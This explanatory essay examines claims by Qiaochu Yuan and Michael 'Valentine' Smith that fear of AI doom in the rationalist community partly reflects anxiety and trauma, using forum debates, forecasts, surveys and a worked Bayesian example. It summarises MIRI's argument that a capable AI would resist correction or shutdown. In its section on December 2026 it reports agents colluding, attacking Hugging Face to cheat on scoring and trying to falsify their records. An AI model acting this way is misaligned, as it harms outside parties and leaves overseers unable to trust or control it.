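# Qiaochu Yuan on AI doom belief as anxiety, trauma and apocalyptic thinking

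## Qiaochu Yuan and the rationalist community

Qiaochu Yuan is a writer trained in mathematics who spent several years in the rationalist community and taught in its workshops. The community grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its centre is Berkeley, California. Many people in it hold AI doom belief, meaning they think advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity, often soon. Yuan has argued, mostly in threads on Twitter (now X), that the intensity of this belief comes partly from anxiety, unprocessed trauma and an apocalyptic way of framing events.

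### The community and its fear of AI

The rationalist community began on blogs, a history Tara Isabella Burton tells in The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* (2023), an essay about people who later drifted away. From 2006 Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people deceive themselves and how they might think better. Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009. In 2013 a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, which attracted the same sort of readers, who were technically minded, happy to argue at length in the comments, and suspicious of emotion as a guide to judgment. Their willingness to take alarming arguments seriously has sometimes served them well. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, which describes the blogs, credits the community with grasping how bad COVID-19 would be while most other people played it down.

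The rationalist community worried about AI from the start. According to Burton, Yudkowsky's chief interest was saving the world from a hostile AI, and he recruited people to the cause largely through a Harry Potter fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words whose hero learns to reason well. Two organisations carried on the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studied how to make a superhuman AI safe and now mostly warns that nobody knows how. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, teaches techniques for thinking and deciding. In a retrospective, CFAR (2017) wrote that MIRI started from mathematical models of agents, while CFAR gave people new thinking tools and watched what happened. CFAR's main product was a four-and-a-half-day retreat, and CFAR (2025) counts about 60 of them between 2012 and early 2020.

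Anna Salamon, who was often in charge of CFAR, gives the clearest account of how much the fear shaped it. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she recalls joining the AI-risk effort in 2008, when perhaps twenty people were doing the work of five full-time jobs. She took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alone. "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," she writes. At workshops she paid most attention to guests who might do safety research in MIRI's style, give money or spread the culture, and was too tired to care much about people with other talents. Donors reinforced this focus, since a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way.

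In December 2016 CFAR made the priority official, announcing in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on the small groups of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Some readers were uneasy. One shared the concern about AI but expected newcomers to face more pressure to accept the community's consensus instead of working the question out for themselves. Another had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR at least looked separate from MIRI.

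The donations and the 2016 announcement fit Salamon's account, although she has a reason to describe the earlier years negatively, since she is explaining why she changed course. CFAR resumed its workshops in 2025 after being nearly dormant for about five years, and she says it no longer plans its work backwards from the goal of AI safety. Newcomers to Berkeley in the earlier years met the argument about AI together with new friends, a possible career and a way to earn respect, and it must have been hard for them to say afterwards which of these had persuaded them.

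### The argument for doom

The argument itself doesn't rely on any of that. A recent version, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), runs roughly as follows. AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. One Go program went from knowing nothing of the game to far surpassing every human player in three days. An AI able to finish long and difficult projects must pursue its goals tenaciously, as a chess engine keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, so people who try to correct it or switch it off become obstacles. Nobody knows how to give it the right goals reliably. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and training shapes visible behaviour without revealing what a system is really aiming at. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a second try is unlikely here because some of the problems appear only once a system is powerful enough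 for a failure to be fatal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

People who accept much of this reasoning can still reach quite different estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who offered 10% over twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments but said in April 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%. Hinton's worry did not come from a CFAR workshop, so life in Berkeley can explain AI doom belief in only some believers.

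### Yuan's record as a mathematician and instructor

Yuan started out as a mathematician. Leinster (2014) introduced them in *Welcome, Qiaochu!* as a new host of The n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics. He described them as a Berkeley graduate student whom readers would already know from the blog Annoying Precision and from MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's research questions.

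Yuan was a prolific and popular writer on LessWrong, with a profile that lists twenty posts between April 2013 and March 2018. Their subjects range from decision theory to a critique of utility functions (the standard mathematical way of representing what an agent wants). The most successful, "Privileging the Question", drew 223 points and 312 comments. Only one post has AI in its title, and it links to a report on China's AI strategy. Despite its title, "Paper Trauma" is about thinking with large sheets of paper. Yuan doesn't argue for or against AI doom in these posts, but repeatedly shows curiosity about motives and feelings.

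In *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* (2013), a report on their first CFAR workshop, Yuan listed several lessons, including that emotions are data about one's own mind, that the mind is part of a body, and that introspection is an unreliable guide to why one does things. Yuan also relayed a test of one's motives. A person who believes they do X to bring about Y imagines that Y has already happened, then asks whether they would still feel moved to do X. If they would, they may have other reasons for doing it. Yuan did not apply the test to AI, but one could do so by asking whether the urgency people feel about the danger would remain if the danger had already passed.

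The same report discusses the fight-or-flight response, which Yuan thought was unpleasant, unhealthy and capable of stopping a person from understanding other people. This came from a CFAR class on "againstness", the bodily sense of being set against someone or something. In the comments, a participant explains that the instructor, Val, had staff put people under stress and then looked for signs such as hunched shoulders and tense muscles. Val is Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder of CFAR who later wrote essays about fear of AI. He and Yuan were already connected through CFAR, so they did not arrive at their shared views independently.

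A year after the workshop, Yuan (2014) wrote in *The January 2013 CFAR workshop* that it had done them large and lasting good, though few of the techniques had stuck. They had gained more from realising that they could use their brain on things other than mathematics, such as a blocked sink. Yuan also wrote that LessWrong underrated changes in emotional attitude as a way to change behaviour. They warned readers not to generalise too freely from their case, because they lived near CFAR and had later taught at its July 2013 workshop and at SPARC, a summer programme that CFAR helped to run.

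In 2017 CFAR trained twelve former participants as instructors. In *CFAR workshop with new instructors in Seattle, 6/7-6/11*, Yuan announced that they were one of the new instructors, who would run the workshop without the core teaching staff. In a report to its alumni, CFAR called the workshop a huge success. Eighteen participants rated it 9.33 overall. They rated the classes below CFAR's usual average (8.22 against 8.57) and the time spent with staff outside class above it (9.53 against 9.14). Yuan's profile at one point listed them as an occasional volunteer instructor and mentor at CFAR who was on trial for a machine-learning post at MIRI. These roles gave Yuan a good view of the community but did not place them among the people who set its direction.

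### The rider and the elephant

Yuan aired their dissatisfaction in a short post of February 2018, *Are you the rider or the elephant?* In this familiar metaphor for the mind, the elephant is fast, wordless, emotional thinking and the rider is slow, deliberate, verbal thinking. CFAR wanted the two to work as a team, but many people Yuan met at introductory workshops seemed to identify with the rider, and treated the elephant as an annoying pet they had to manage before they could get on with their lives. Yuan identified mostly with the elephant, and suspected that this difference lay behind all the disagreements they had been having lately. They added that some things that matter, even for rationality, can be communicated only from elephant to elephant, which presumably rules out a LessWrong post.

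Several readers objected. One compared the conscious mind to a company's public relations department and argued that people are right to be wary of anyone who wants to get around it, because when critical standards drop, criticism of the practice itself is often the first thing lost. Yuan replied that exercises in open emotional conversation, which enthusiasts call authentic relating, have a bad early stage. Yuan had mostly come through it, they said, stronger and better at reading people. Another reader agreed that Yuan had become more fun to deal with, and knew of at least two others whom such practices had helped, but also of at least two people who had become much worse company, probably for the same reason. The reader allowed that the overall effect might be noise, but said the changes seemed large enough to make that somewhat unlikely.

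That exchange is friendlier than most arguments about AI doom, but it has the same difficulty. If the evidence for a claim about the mind can only be felt, a sceptic who does not feel it cannot check the claim, and the claimant can always answer that the sceptic is too much the rider to notice. Yuan did not quite say this, but they did ask one doubter to consider the weaker hypothesis that some people can communicate such things without knowing how to explain them. That is plausible, since many people can cycle without being able to explain how.

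### The post-rationalists

Other people were moving in a similar direction. Burton describes the post-rationalists as a loose subculture, mostly on Twitter, of former rationalists and former effective altruists (members of a neighbouring movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). They object that pursuing measurable goals, including a lower risk from AI, crowded out the parts of life that can't be measured. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told her that he had lived with something like a vitamin deficiency and assumed that thinking clearly required it. He had even screened potential friends for their value as allies in work on existential risk. He came to see intuition as a powerful way to find the truth, and thought rationalists neglected it because it sounded like "woo", or mysticism.

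Post-rationalists are accordingly open to ritual, meditation and even Tarot. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, told Burton that rationalists called cravings for such things "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt and other non-foods, which is often a sign of a nutrient deficiency. Yuan used the same word in the discussion under the elephant post, where a reader had teased them about giving in to the wish to watch television. Yuan answered that the wish might be a poor guide to what a person needs, but that the remedy was to get better at listening to oneself.

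This is persuasive as a complaint about how people live, at least for those who made it. Burton talked largely to people who had become disillusioned, and they cannot tell us how many others were content. But the complaint does not answer MIRI, because someone can be starved of friendship while working on a real danger. A movement whose unofficial motto, according to one of Burton's contacts, is that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring is also poorly placed to correct anyone's probabilities. Nor does Burton's account fit a simple division between calm people who left and frightened people who stayed. She sees the optimism of rationalist culture giving way to what she calls "techno-apocalypticism" in the wider turn towards post-rationalism.

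"Former insider" is a safer description of Yuan than "postrationalist". Burton uses the latter term for the subculture she met, and places Alterman somewhere within it. In LessWrong comments after the elephant post, Yuan describes a comparable drift but doesn't use the word. They had gradually become averse to every CFAR technique they tried, and they doubted that most of the ambition around them, or their own, came from genuine compassion. They had also mostly given up on rationalist Berkeley as a possible "village", because they thought something had gone wrong deep in the community, and that it had to do with how "the Mission" affected people's psychology. The Mission here almost certainly means saving the world, above all from AI. Yuan had written twenty pages on what was wrong with Berkeley, and at that point was showing them only to people who asked.

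## A similar argument by Valentine, and its test date of 2028

Michael "Valentine" Smith, who taught the class on bodily stress at Yuan's first CFAR workshop, has made a similar argument in two long essays on LessWrong. Valentine writes in his LessWrong profile that he had been trying to save the world for about ten years when he co-founded CFAR in 2012. He left in 2018. Two years later he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and tried to quit outright. In November 2022 he posted "Here's the exit" for readers who wanted to do the same.

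### How fear of AI might sustain itself

Valentine starts from distress that has nothing to do with AI. Someone carries a pain or terror in the body that they can't bear to notice, so they learn to distract themselves from it. Hard thinking works very well for this, especially for people who are good at it. But the body stays on alert, so the mind looks for something in the world that would justify so much alarm, and human extinction would justify it better than most things. Whenever some of the old fear comes up, the person now takes it for fear of AI and responds by thinking harder about AI. This brings some relief because it draws attention away from the body. But the original distress remains, and the thinking turns up new reasons for alarm, so the cycle begins again.

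Valentine sees this as an addiction, in which thinking about catastrophe does for the frightened person what drink does for an alcoholic. He remembers 2015 and 2016 as the worst years. Everything felt epic, and even how CFAR handled rubbish at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he collapsed into despair. He thinks excitement and collapse are the two inborn responses to fight-or-flight energy, so a person can swing between them while the underlying alarm stays the same.

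One reader doubted that addiction needs an unbearable feeling behind it, because about a billion people depend on caffeine and they can't all be numbing agony. Valentine answered that tiredness becomes intolerable once people decide they mustn't be tired. The reader thought "unpleasant" was a better word. That word makes the theory easier to believe, since plenty of people put off an unpleasant feeling by working. But it also weakens the theory, because a mild wish to avoid a feeling would hardly convince anyone that humanity is about to die.

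Valentine allows that the usual arguments for AI doom, such as the one about companies racing each other, may be perfectly correct. He complains that people on LessWrong, taken together, are mostly feeding the fear while they believe they are working on the problem. As support, he describes his own history and invites readers to look for the same pattern in themselves. The post drew 100 points and 178 comments. Some readers recognised themselves at once, and one asked for a way to tell who is caught in the cycle, which the essay lacks. This reader wrote that a heart that beats faster at the thought of AI wouldn't settle it, but a list of a dozen such signs might help. Even then, a well-founded fear would presumably produce many of the same signs.

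Valentine advises people to feel the fear directly. When thoughts about AI come up, the person pauses, notices their body, breathes for a few seconds and carries on. They can begin with plain facts, such as that they are looking at a screen and can feel their feet. Valentine wants people to do this kindly and in small doses. He warns that the fear may get worse before it fades, as in withdrawal, and that some people go blank when they first look inward. He also recommends Irene Lyon, who teaches a trauma-based approach in free videos. One reader compared this to sending an alcoholic friend a link to the Alcoholics Anonymous homepage. Still, the exercise takes only a few seconds, and a person can try it without accepting the theory.

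### Whether the fear has to go first

The essay became contentious because Valentine wrote that people who are still "drunk" on the fear can't see the real problem clearly, and that their efforts to solve it make things worse.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo found much of the essay useful, and said that paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance at reading it. But he rejected the choice between getting sober and staying drunk. He argued that people can do good and important work while they gradually come to terms with their emotions, and that almost everyone who has done such work was somewhere in the middle of that process. He also thought that "process your trauma first" could take over a person's life much as "keep track of everything that might affect AI" could. Another commenter said that trying to fix themselves had paralysed them for a time, and several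 of their friends too.

Valentine called this a straw man. He did not endorse the claim that people should deal with their traumas before doing the work, and he wasn't sure anyone could deal with all of them, but he did think they must first see through this one illusion. Ngo disagreed with that too, and asked how seeing through the illusion was related to healing trauma. Valentine replied that the two were practically the same for the kind of person he was describing. So in his view, a frightened researcher need not heal everything, but must still resolve one particular trauma, or at least learn to catch it before it affects what they do. Until then, he saw basically no point in their working on AI risk.

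Ngo's argument is stronger than Valentine's for technical work, because other people can check a proof or an experiment whatever state of mind its author was in. Ngo granted that his point holds less well for high-level strategy. Valentine's example of the damage, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also concerns judgement about money and plans, which fear can distort for years before anyone finds out.

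### A date for reconsidering

Valentine is more careful in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) than in his earlier argument. He admits he isn't sure that his explanation fits LessWrong, and offers it as one plausible example of how dread could exceed what the facts justify. He now traces the distress to infancy, before the child has words or a notion of other people. In his account, a baby whom nobody held comes to experience the world itself as horrifying. As an adult, that person "cries" by telling others how horrifying things are. If they agree, it feels a little like being heard, but the infant's need to be held is still unmet, so the next cry has to be louder. A group of such people could make one another more and more gloomy, even about a real danger. Several readers doubted that trauma explains so much, and Valentine replied that he wasn't attached to that part.

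He also objects to how the community recruits. He thinks its strategy for about two decades has been to frighten people into giving money, frightening others or, sometimes, doing research. That would make sense in a burning house, but in one sinking into quicksand over decades it only adds exhaustion to the danger, because nobody can stay in fight-or-flight for that long. Salamon's account of her frightened, exhausted years at CFAR fits this description well.

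Valentine proposes that LessWrong pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today" (mid-2025). He compares this to a stop-loss order, in which an investor commits in advance to selling a share if it falls to a set price. The date came from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Valentine wasn't asking anyone to stop focusing on doom in the meantime, and had even preordered Yudkowsky's new book about the danger.

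Valentine could not say exactly what he meant by "basically the same", and hoped that readers would help. Some outcomes would plainly make his suggestion irrelevant, such as human extinction, a blatant collapse of global supply chains, or success in dealing with AI. He expected something like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. People in 2028 would say that their timelines had been a little short, but that AGI (AI about as capable as a person at most things) was just around the corner. On this reading, AI could improve a great deal by 2028 and the situation could still be "basically the same", so long as the dread had grown and the disaster had come no nearer. But people can observe only how near others think a disaster is, not how near it actually is.

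Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the date was wrong. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so 2028 would arrive before about 80% of the predictions on record had come due. Another commenter expected both sides to feel vindicated, with Valentine concluding that rationalists never change their minds about doom and the rationalists replying that they had never promised it by 2028. A third pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence is coming but almost none about how dangerous it will be.

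Valentine had thought that people were making predictions that could soon fail. When he found that they mostly weren't, he conceded on the 2028 date, but he still wanted some check, because a belief that nobody can test for a decade reminded him of astrology. Two readers proposed checks that don't depend on a date. One suggested comparing what people dwell on with what is strategically useful. This reader argued that timelines grip people emotionally far more than they matter to strategy, while research into the inner workings of AI systems matters more than it grips them, so a community that talks mostly about timelines is showing that emotion drives its attention. The other suggested measuring how believers feel, with a standard mood questionnaire or a smartwatch, and then seeing whether those who take up meditation or exercise become less likely to believe. Valentine liked this idea but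 said he was badly placed to carry it out. It is a better test than his own because it would test the mechanism directly instead of waiting to see what AI does.

### The test in December 2026

With thirteen months to go, the situation does not feel basically the same as it did in mid-2025. The clearest reason is an incident in July 2026, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for the AI evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given hacking exercises to a large number of AI agents isolated from one another, and some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Some agents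 risked failing their own task to run experiments for the benefit of the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done.

In the discussion of his essay, Valentine asked how one could tell a situation that is getting worse from one that only feels worse. The Hugging Face attack belongs to the first kind. It left more than a thousand transcripts for outsiders to analyse, and even a calm reader can find in them the stubborn pursuit of a goal that MIRI predicts. The attack fell far short of doom, since the agents were trying to get a passing score, not power over anybody. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Anyone listening for a Shepard tone would notice the phrase "the last one", but that doesn't make the judgement wrong.

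The forecast timelines first lengthened, as Valentine expected, and then shortened. Kokotajlo told him in 2025 that his own timelines had lengthened by about a year. Some months later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and superintelligence to 2034. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly further. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

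Shorter forecasts don't refute Valentine by themselves, because he thinks fear may have distorted the forecasters' judgement. The reasons behind the forecasts are stronger evidence. The November update rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and critics can dispute that estimate with their own figures.

The new forecasts have also made January 2028 a better test date than it was when Valentine chose it. If AI still can't replace the best researchers by then, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about something definite, and won't be able to say it had meant the 2030s. The exception for a deliberate slowdown leaves some room for argument. Valentine anticipated this in 2025, when he noted that people could say a prediction had failed because of the alarm it caused.

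The test probably won't apply, because too much has changed for anyone to call the situation the same. That would neither support nor weaken his psychological claim. He told a commenter that a person can have a panic attack in a building that really is on fire.

### Valentine and Yuan

Valentine and Yuan agree that anxiety and trauma feed the fear of AI, and that people can learn something about their reasons by paying attention to their bodies. They differ over how much this explains. In 2022 Valentine wrote that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in a kind of illusion. Yuan claims that anxiety and trauma account for only part of the intensity of belief in AI doom, so people can also be frightened because they have followed the argument. By 2025 Valentine had moved much closer to Yuan's position.

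Yuan and Valentine also differ on where the harm began. Yuan blamed "the Mission", so for them it began with the cause and the community around it. In Valentine's account, the person was frightened and hurt in infancy, long before hearing of AI, and brought the horror to the community. Both accounts could be true of the same person, but they suggest different remedies. Someone harmed by the Mission might recover by leaving Berkeley, but on Valentine's account they would take the old pain with them and might attach it to something else.

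Yuan's LessWrong posts also contain nothing like Valentine's rule that people must see through the fear before they can usefully work on AI. The check on motives that Yuan relayed in 2013 is much more modest than Valentine's 2028 test date for the whole community, because one person can run it alone.

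## What a psychological explanation shows about the belief

Yuan and Valentine both trace AI doom belief partly to fear. If they are right, their explanation can be a reason to trust the belief less. How much less depends on whether a person was relying on the believers' judgement or on arguments they could check.

### The charge of Bulverism

C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. The explanation may well be accurate, but nobody has yet shown that there is a mistake to explain. In the discussion under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a reader who agreed with several of Valentine's points and expected 2028 to look mostly like 2025 told him that the trauma part was too much like Bulverism.

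Valentine replied that he didn't mean people were wrong because of their trauma. He wanted both sides to name signs that would show whether he was right, and to check them later. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said the chance that AI risk is only psychological projection was close to zero.

That answers the simple form of the charge against Valentine. Another reader made a stronger charge, that the essay concludes both that the argument for doom is wrong and that the people making it can't judge it because of their trauma. The second half is harder to dismiss, because Valentine did say that if fear distorts perception badly enough, people have to sort out the distortion before they can tell whether doom is coming. The reader thought this came close to making people doubt their own grip on reality, and suspected that it was why the essay annoyed some of them.

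Another commenter made the best point in the exchange, which was that people can be terrified whether or not the world is in danger, so their terror doesn't settle whether it is. At worst, it makes some of the arguments useless as evidence, which leaves people with the probability they would have given without those arguments. The commenter added that 5–20% is a fairly popular estimate for doom within ten years, and that lowering it slightly would hardly change what anyone ought to do.

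### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how far the inference from fear goes. All the numbers here are invented. Someone who has never studied the case for AI doom gives it a probability of 20%. They then learn that a friend believes in it. The friend is a fairly good judge, who would believe with probability 0.8 if doom were really coming and 0.2 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of doom is now

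(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%.

Now suppose that the friend is a fearful person, who would believe with probability 0.9 if doom were coming and 0.6 if it weren't. The same calculation gives

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

So a person who had gone up to 50% on the friend's word, and only then found out about the fear, should come down to about 27%. This large drop is the sound part of the inference from "fear drives this belief" to "trust this belief less". But 27% is still above the original 20%. If the friend would have believed in doom whatever the facts were, their belief would carry no information and the probability would stay at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if the friend were more likely to believe in doom when it was false than when it was true, which neither Yuan nor Valentine suggests.

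People who explain beliefs by fear rarely mention that reassurance from someone inclined to panic is strong evidence. With the same numbers, if this fearful friend looks into AI and decides that doom is not coming, the probability falls from 20% to about 6%, just as it would if the good judge decided the same.

A group's testimony is also weaker when its members get their beliefs from each other, even if none of them is unusually fearful. Suppose an outsider puts the probability of doom at 50% after learning that one good judge believes in it. A second good judge who reached the same belief separately would raise that to 80%, but one who believes only because the first does would leave it at 50%. Many believers in Berkeley read the same essays and went to the same parties, so an outsider shouldn't count them as hundreds of separate witnesses.

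A psychological explanation of a belief doesn't affect an argument that people can check without trusting whoever makes it. For example, whether training an AI system reveals the system's real goals doesn't depend on the mental state of MIRI's staff. But MIRI's estimate of more than 90% also rests on its leaders' sense of how hard the problem is and how governments will behave. Outsiders can't fully check that sense, so they have to take it partly on trust, and evidence that fear had shaped it would be a good reason to discount the estimate.

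### Which came first

The example assumes that the friend was fearful before hearing about AI, but in the two fullest accounts of distress in and around the rationalist community, much of it comes afterwards.

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) describes working as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, a job she chose over a better-paid one at Google. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelics. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle around MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions.

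Taylor mainly blames the working environment. In early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away, and MIRI's and CFAR's leaders came to similar views. MIRI then became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI might arrive, arguing that open discussion could bring AI sooner and so make it more dangerous. She writes that after more than a year of this, it was hardly surprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her mind. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she adds that her job involved thinking about AI that might torture astronomical numbers of people. Her delusion that she was creating hell seemed to her a natural extension of that work.

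Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind Slate Star Codex, gave a rival explanation in a comment on Taylor's first post. He blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI, which he said made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and encouraged them to take psychedelics. He conceded that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. Taylor answered that she was already taking psychedelics, and already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully, before she talked much with the former head. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew him well also said that he was not the main cause. Taylor thinks the structure of the situation mattered more than any individual, and she recommends that people discuss psychology less and sociology more.

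Taylor and Alexander disagree sharply, but neither describes old trauma turning into belief in AI doom. Taylor's case fits that story poorly, because she was in great distress and still doubted that human-level AI was close. Someone told her that doubting it meant thinking she was better than Yudkowsky at knowing whose judgement to trust. Pressure like this can produce belief without evidence or trauma, which is a good reason to discount what people around MIRI said about timelines in 2017. Yet their forecast of five to fifteen years meant 2022 to 2032, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 falls within that range, so people may have spread the earlier forecast for bad reasons and still have been about right.

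For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Several of the groups had become abusive, and one has links to six violent deaths. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, so Brennan had unusual access but little distance from the subject. Most of the interviewees said that isolation and bad leaders had made things worse, but insisted that the core cause was people taking strange ideas seriously and acting on them. Academics who study such groups often take the opposite view and treat the members' beliefs as excuses for what is really coercion.

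In Brennan's account, AI is mainly a source of pressure. People who think extinction is near find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, and many of them lack the skills to work on AI safety. Someone who thinks that depression or trauma is stopping them from saving humanity will do almost anything to fix it. Brennan believes this is why many people keep having tense conversations, sometimes ten hours long, about their own and one another's psychology. So in Brennan's account fixation on AI leads people to look for buried distress, while Valentine's theory is that such distress causes the fixation.

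But Brennan also describes distress that came first. Yudkowsky seems to promise in his essays that readers can learn to solve all their problems and help shape the future, which appeals most to people with serious problems. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position because of mental illness, past abuse, unemployment or trouble paying rent. This is the best support for Yuan in either account, since it explains how distressed people could come to join a community where they will hear the argument for doom. Their distress on arrival doesn't explain what persuaded them once they were there.

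Mike Blume, one of the interviewees, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into a shared house meant for talented young rationalists. He would get out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. His mood improved, and he is now a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health. His distress came before the belief, but the belief seems to have helped him out of it.

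Comments on Valentine's 2025 essay are just as mixed. Kokotajlo wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have his timelines lengthen again, which suggests that his mood followed his forecast. Another commenter took about ten years to get over their despair at learning about such risks and falling short of their own moral standards. A third thought doom before 2030 was quite plausible but said they weren't usually scared. Someone else proposed that gloom can be a comfort because expecting the world to end gives people an excuse to avoid small problems like doing the dishes, which would explain belief in doom without any hidden terror.

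Brennan's interviews can't show that distress is more common among people who worry about AI, because Brennan picked groups that had gone wrong. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* compared survey figures for people in AI safety with figures for early-career academics. In the AI safety survey, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, while 26.5% of the academics had symptoms of a depressive disorder. In AI safety, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, while 51% of academics had considered leaving because of their mental health. The questions were too different for a close comparison, but the commenter had reason to doubt that AI safety work does unusual harm.

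### What surveys have measured

A proper test of Yuan's account would measure anxiety or childhood adversity in a large group of people, ask them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and compare the two. No such study seems to exist for either rationalists or the general public.

The nearest study is Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. In June 2023 they recruited 402 US residents online and had about half of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Everyone then answered questions about AI and took standard tests of personality and loneliness. People who scored higher on loneliness or on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. Hedrih reports the direction of these links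 but not their size. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", so the study mostly compares people who don't believe in AI doom. Because it measured everyone only once, it also can't show whether anxiety makes people wary of AI or whether some other trait that anxious people share does.

Earlier research comes a little closer to Valentine's story of the baby nobody held. *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), a paper on personality, cites a link between negative attitudes to AI and attachment anxiety, a fear of rejection or abandonment that many psychologists trace partly to early childhood. It also lists exposure to dystopian science fiction as a predictor. But disliking AI is very different from expecting it to kill everyone, and many people dislike it because they worry about their jobs.

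Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning, asked people about 16 worries related to AI. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation. Temperament could produce this pattern, but so could a considered opinion that AI will be very powerful, since that is a reason to worry about most of the 16.

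General research on apocalyptic belief gives Yuan's view some indirect support. Matthew Billet and colleagues' *End of world beliefs are common* (2026) draws on surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. According to the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the US national sample thought the world would end within their lifetime, and such beliefs were strongly linked to how people saw global risks. Rationalists are probably not entirely immune to such a common way of thinking. However, Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who think they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. So apocalyptic thinking may sometimes calm people, which would be unexpected if it were only a form of fear.

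### Worry outside the community

Many people with no connection to one community in Berkeley are afraid of AI, which they shouldn't be if that community's psychology explained the fear. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll of Americans from September 2026, in which 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

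This is strong evidence that people don't need LessWrong to worry. It is weaker evidence about AI doom belief, because a person can be very concerned about a 5% chance of extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Poll answers also don't always reflect conviction. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, recalls a 2012 Ipsos poll in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of them seem to have acted on this, for example by taking out large loans they never expected to repay. Taylor's pay cut to work at MIRI is much better evidence of conviction.

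Valentine replies to the point about outsiders by saying that gloomy predictions spread more easily just because they are gloomy. He told readers in 2025 that this interested him more than who had made a given prediction, and that trauma was the most detailed explanation he had. The broader claim is much easier to accept because it doesn't require anyone to have had an unusual childhood. Public opinion isn't wholly independent evidence either, because rationalists were among the first to warn about AI and their warnings have reached millions of people.

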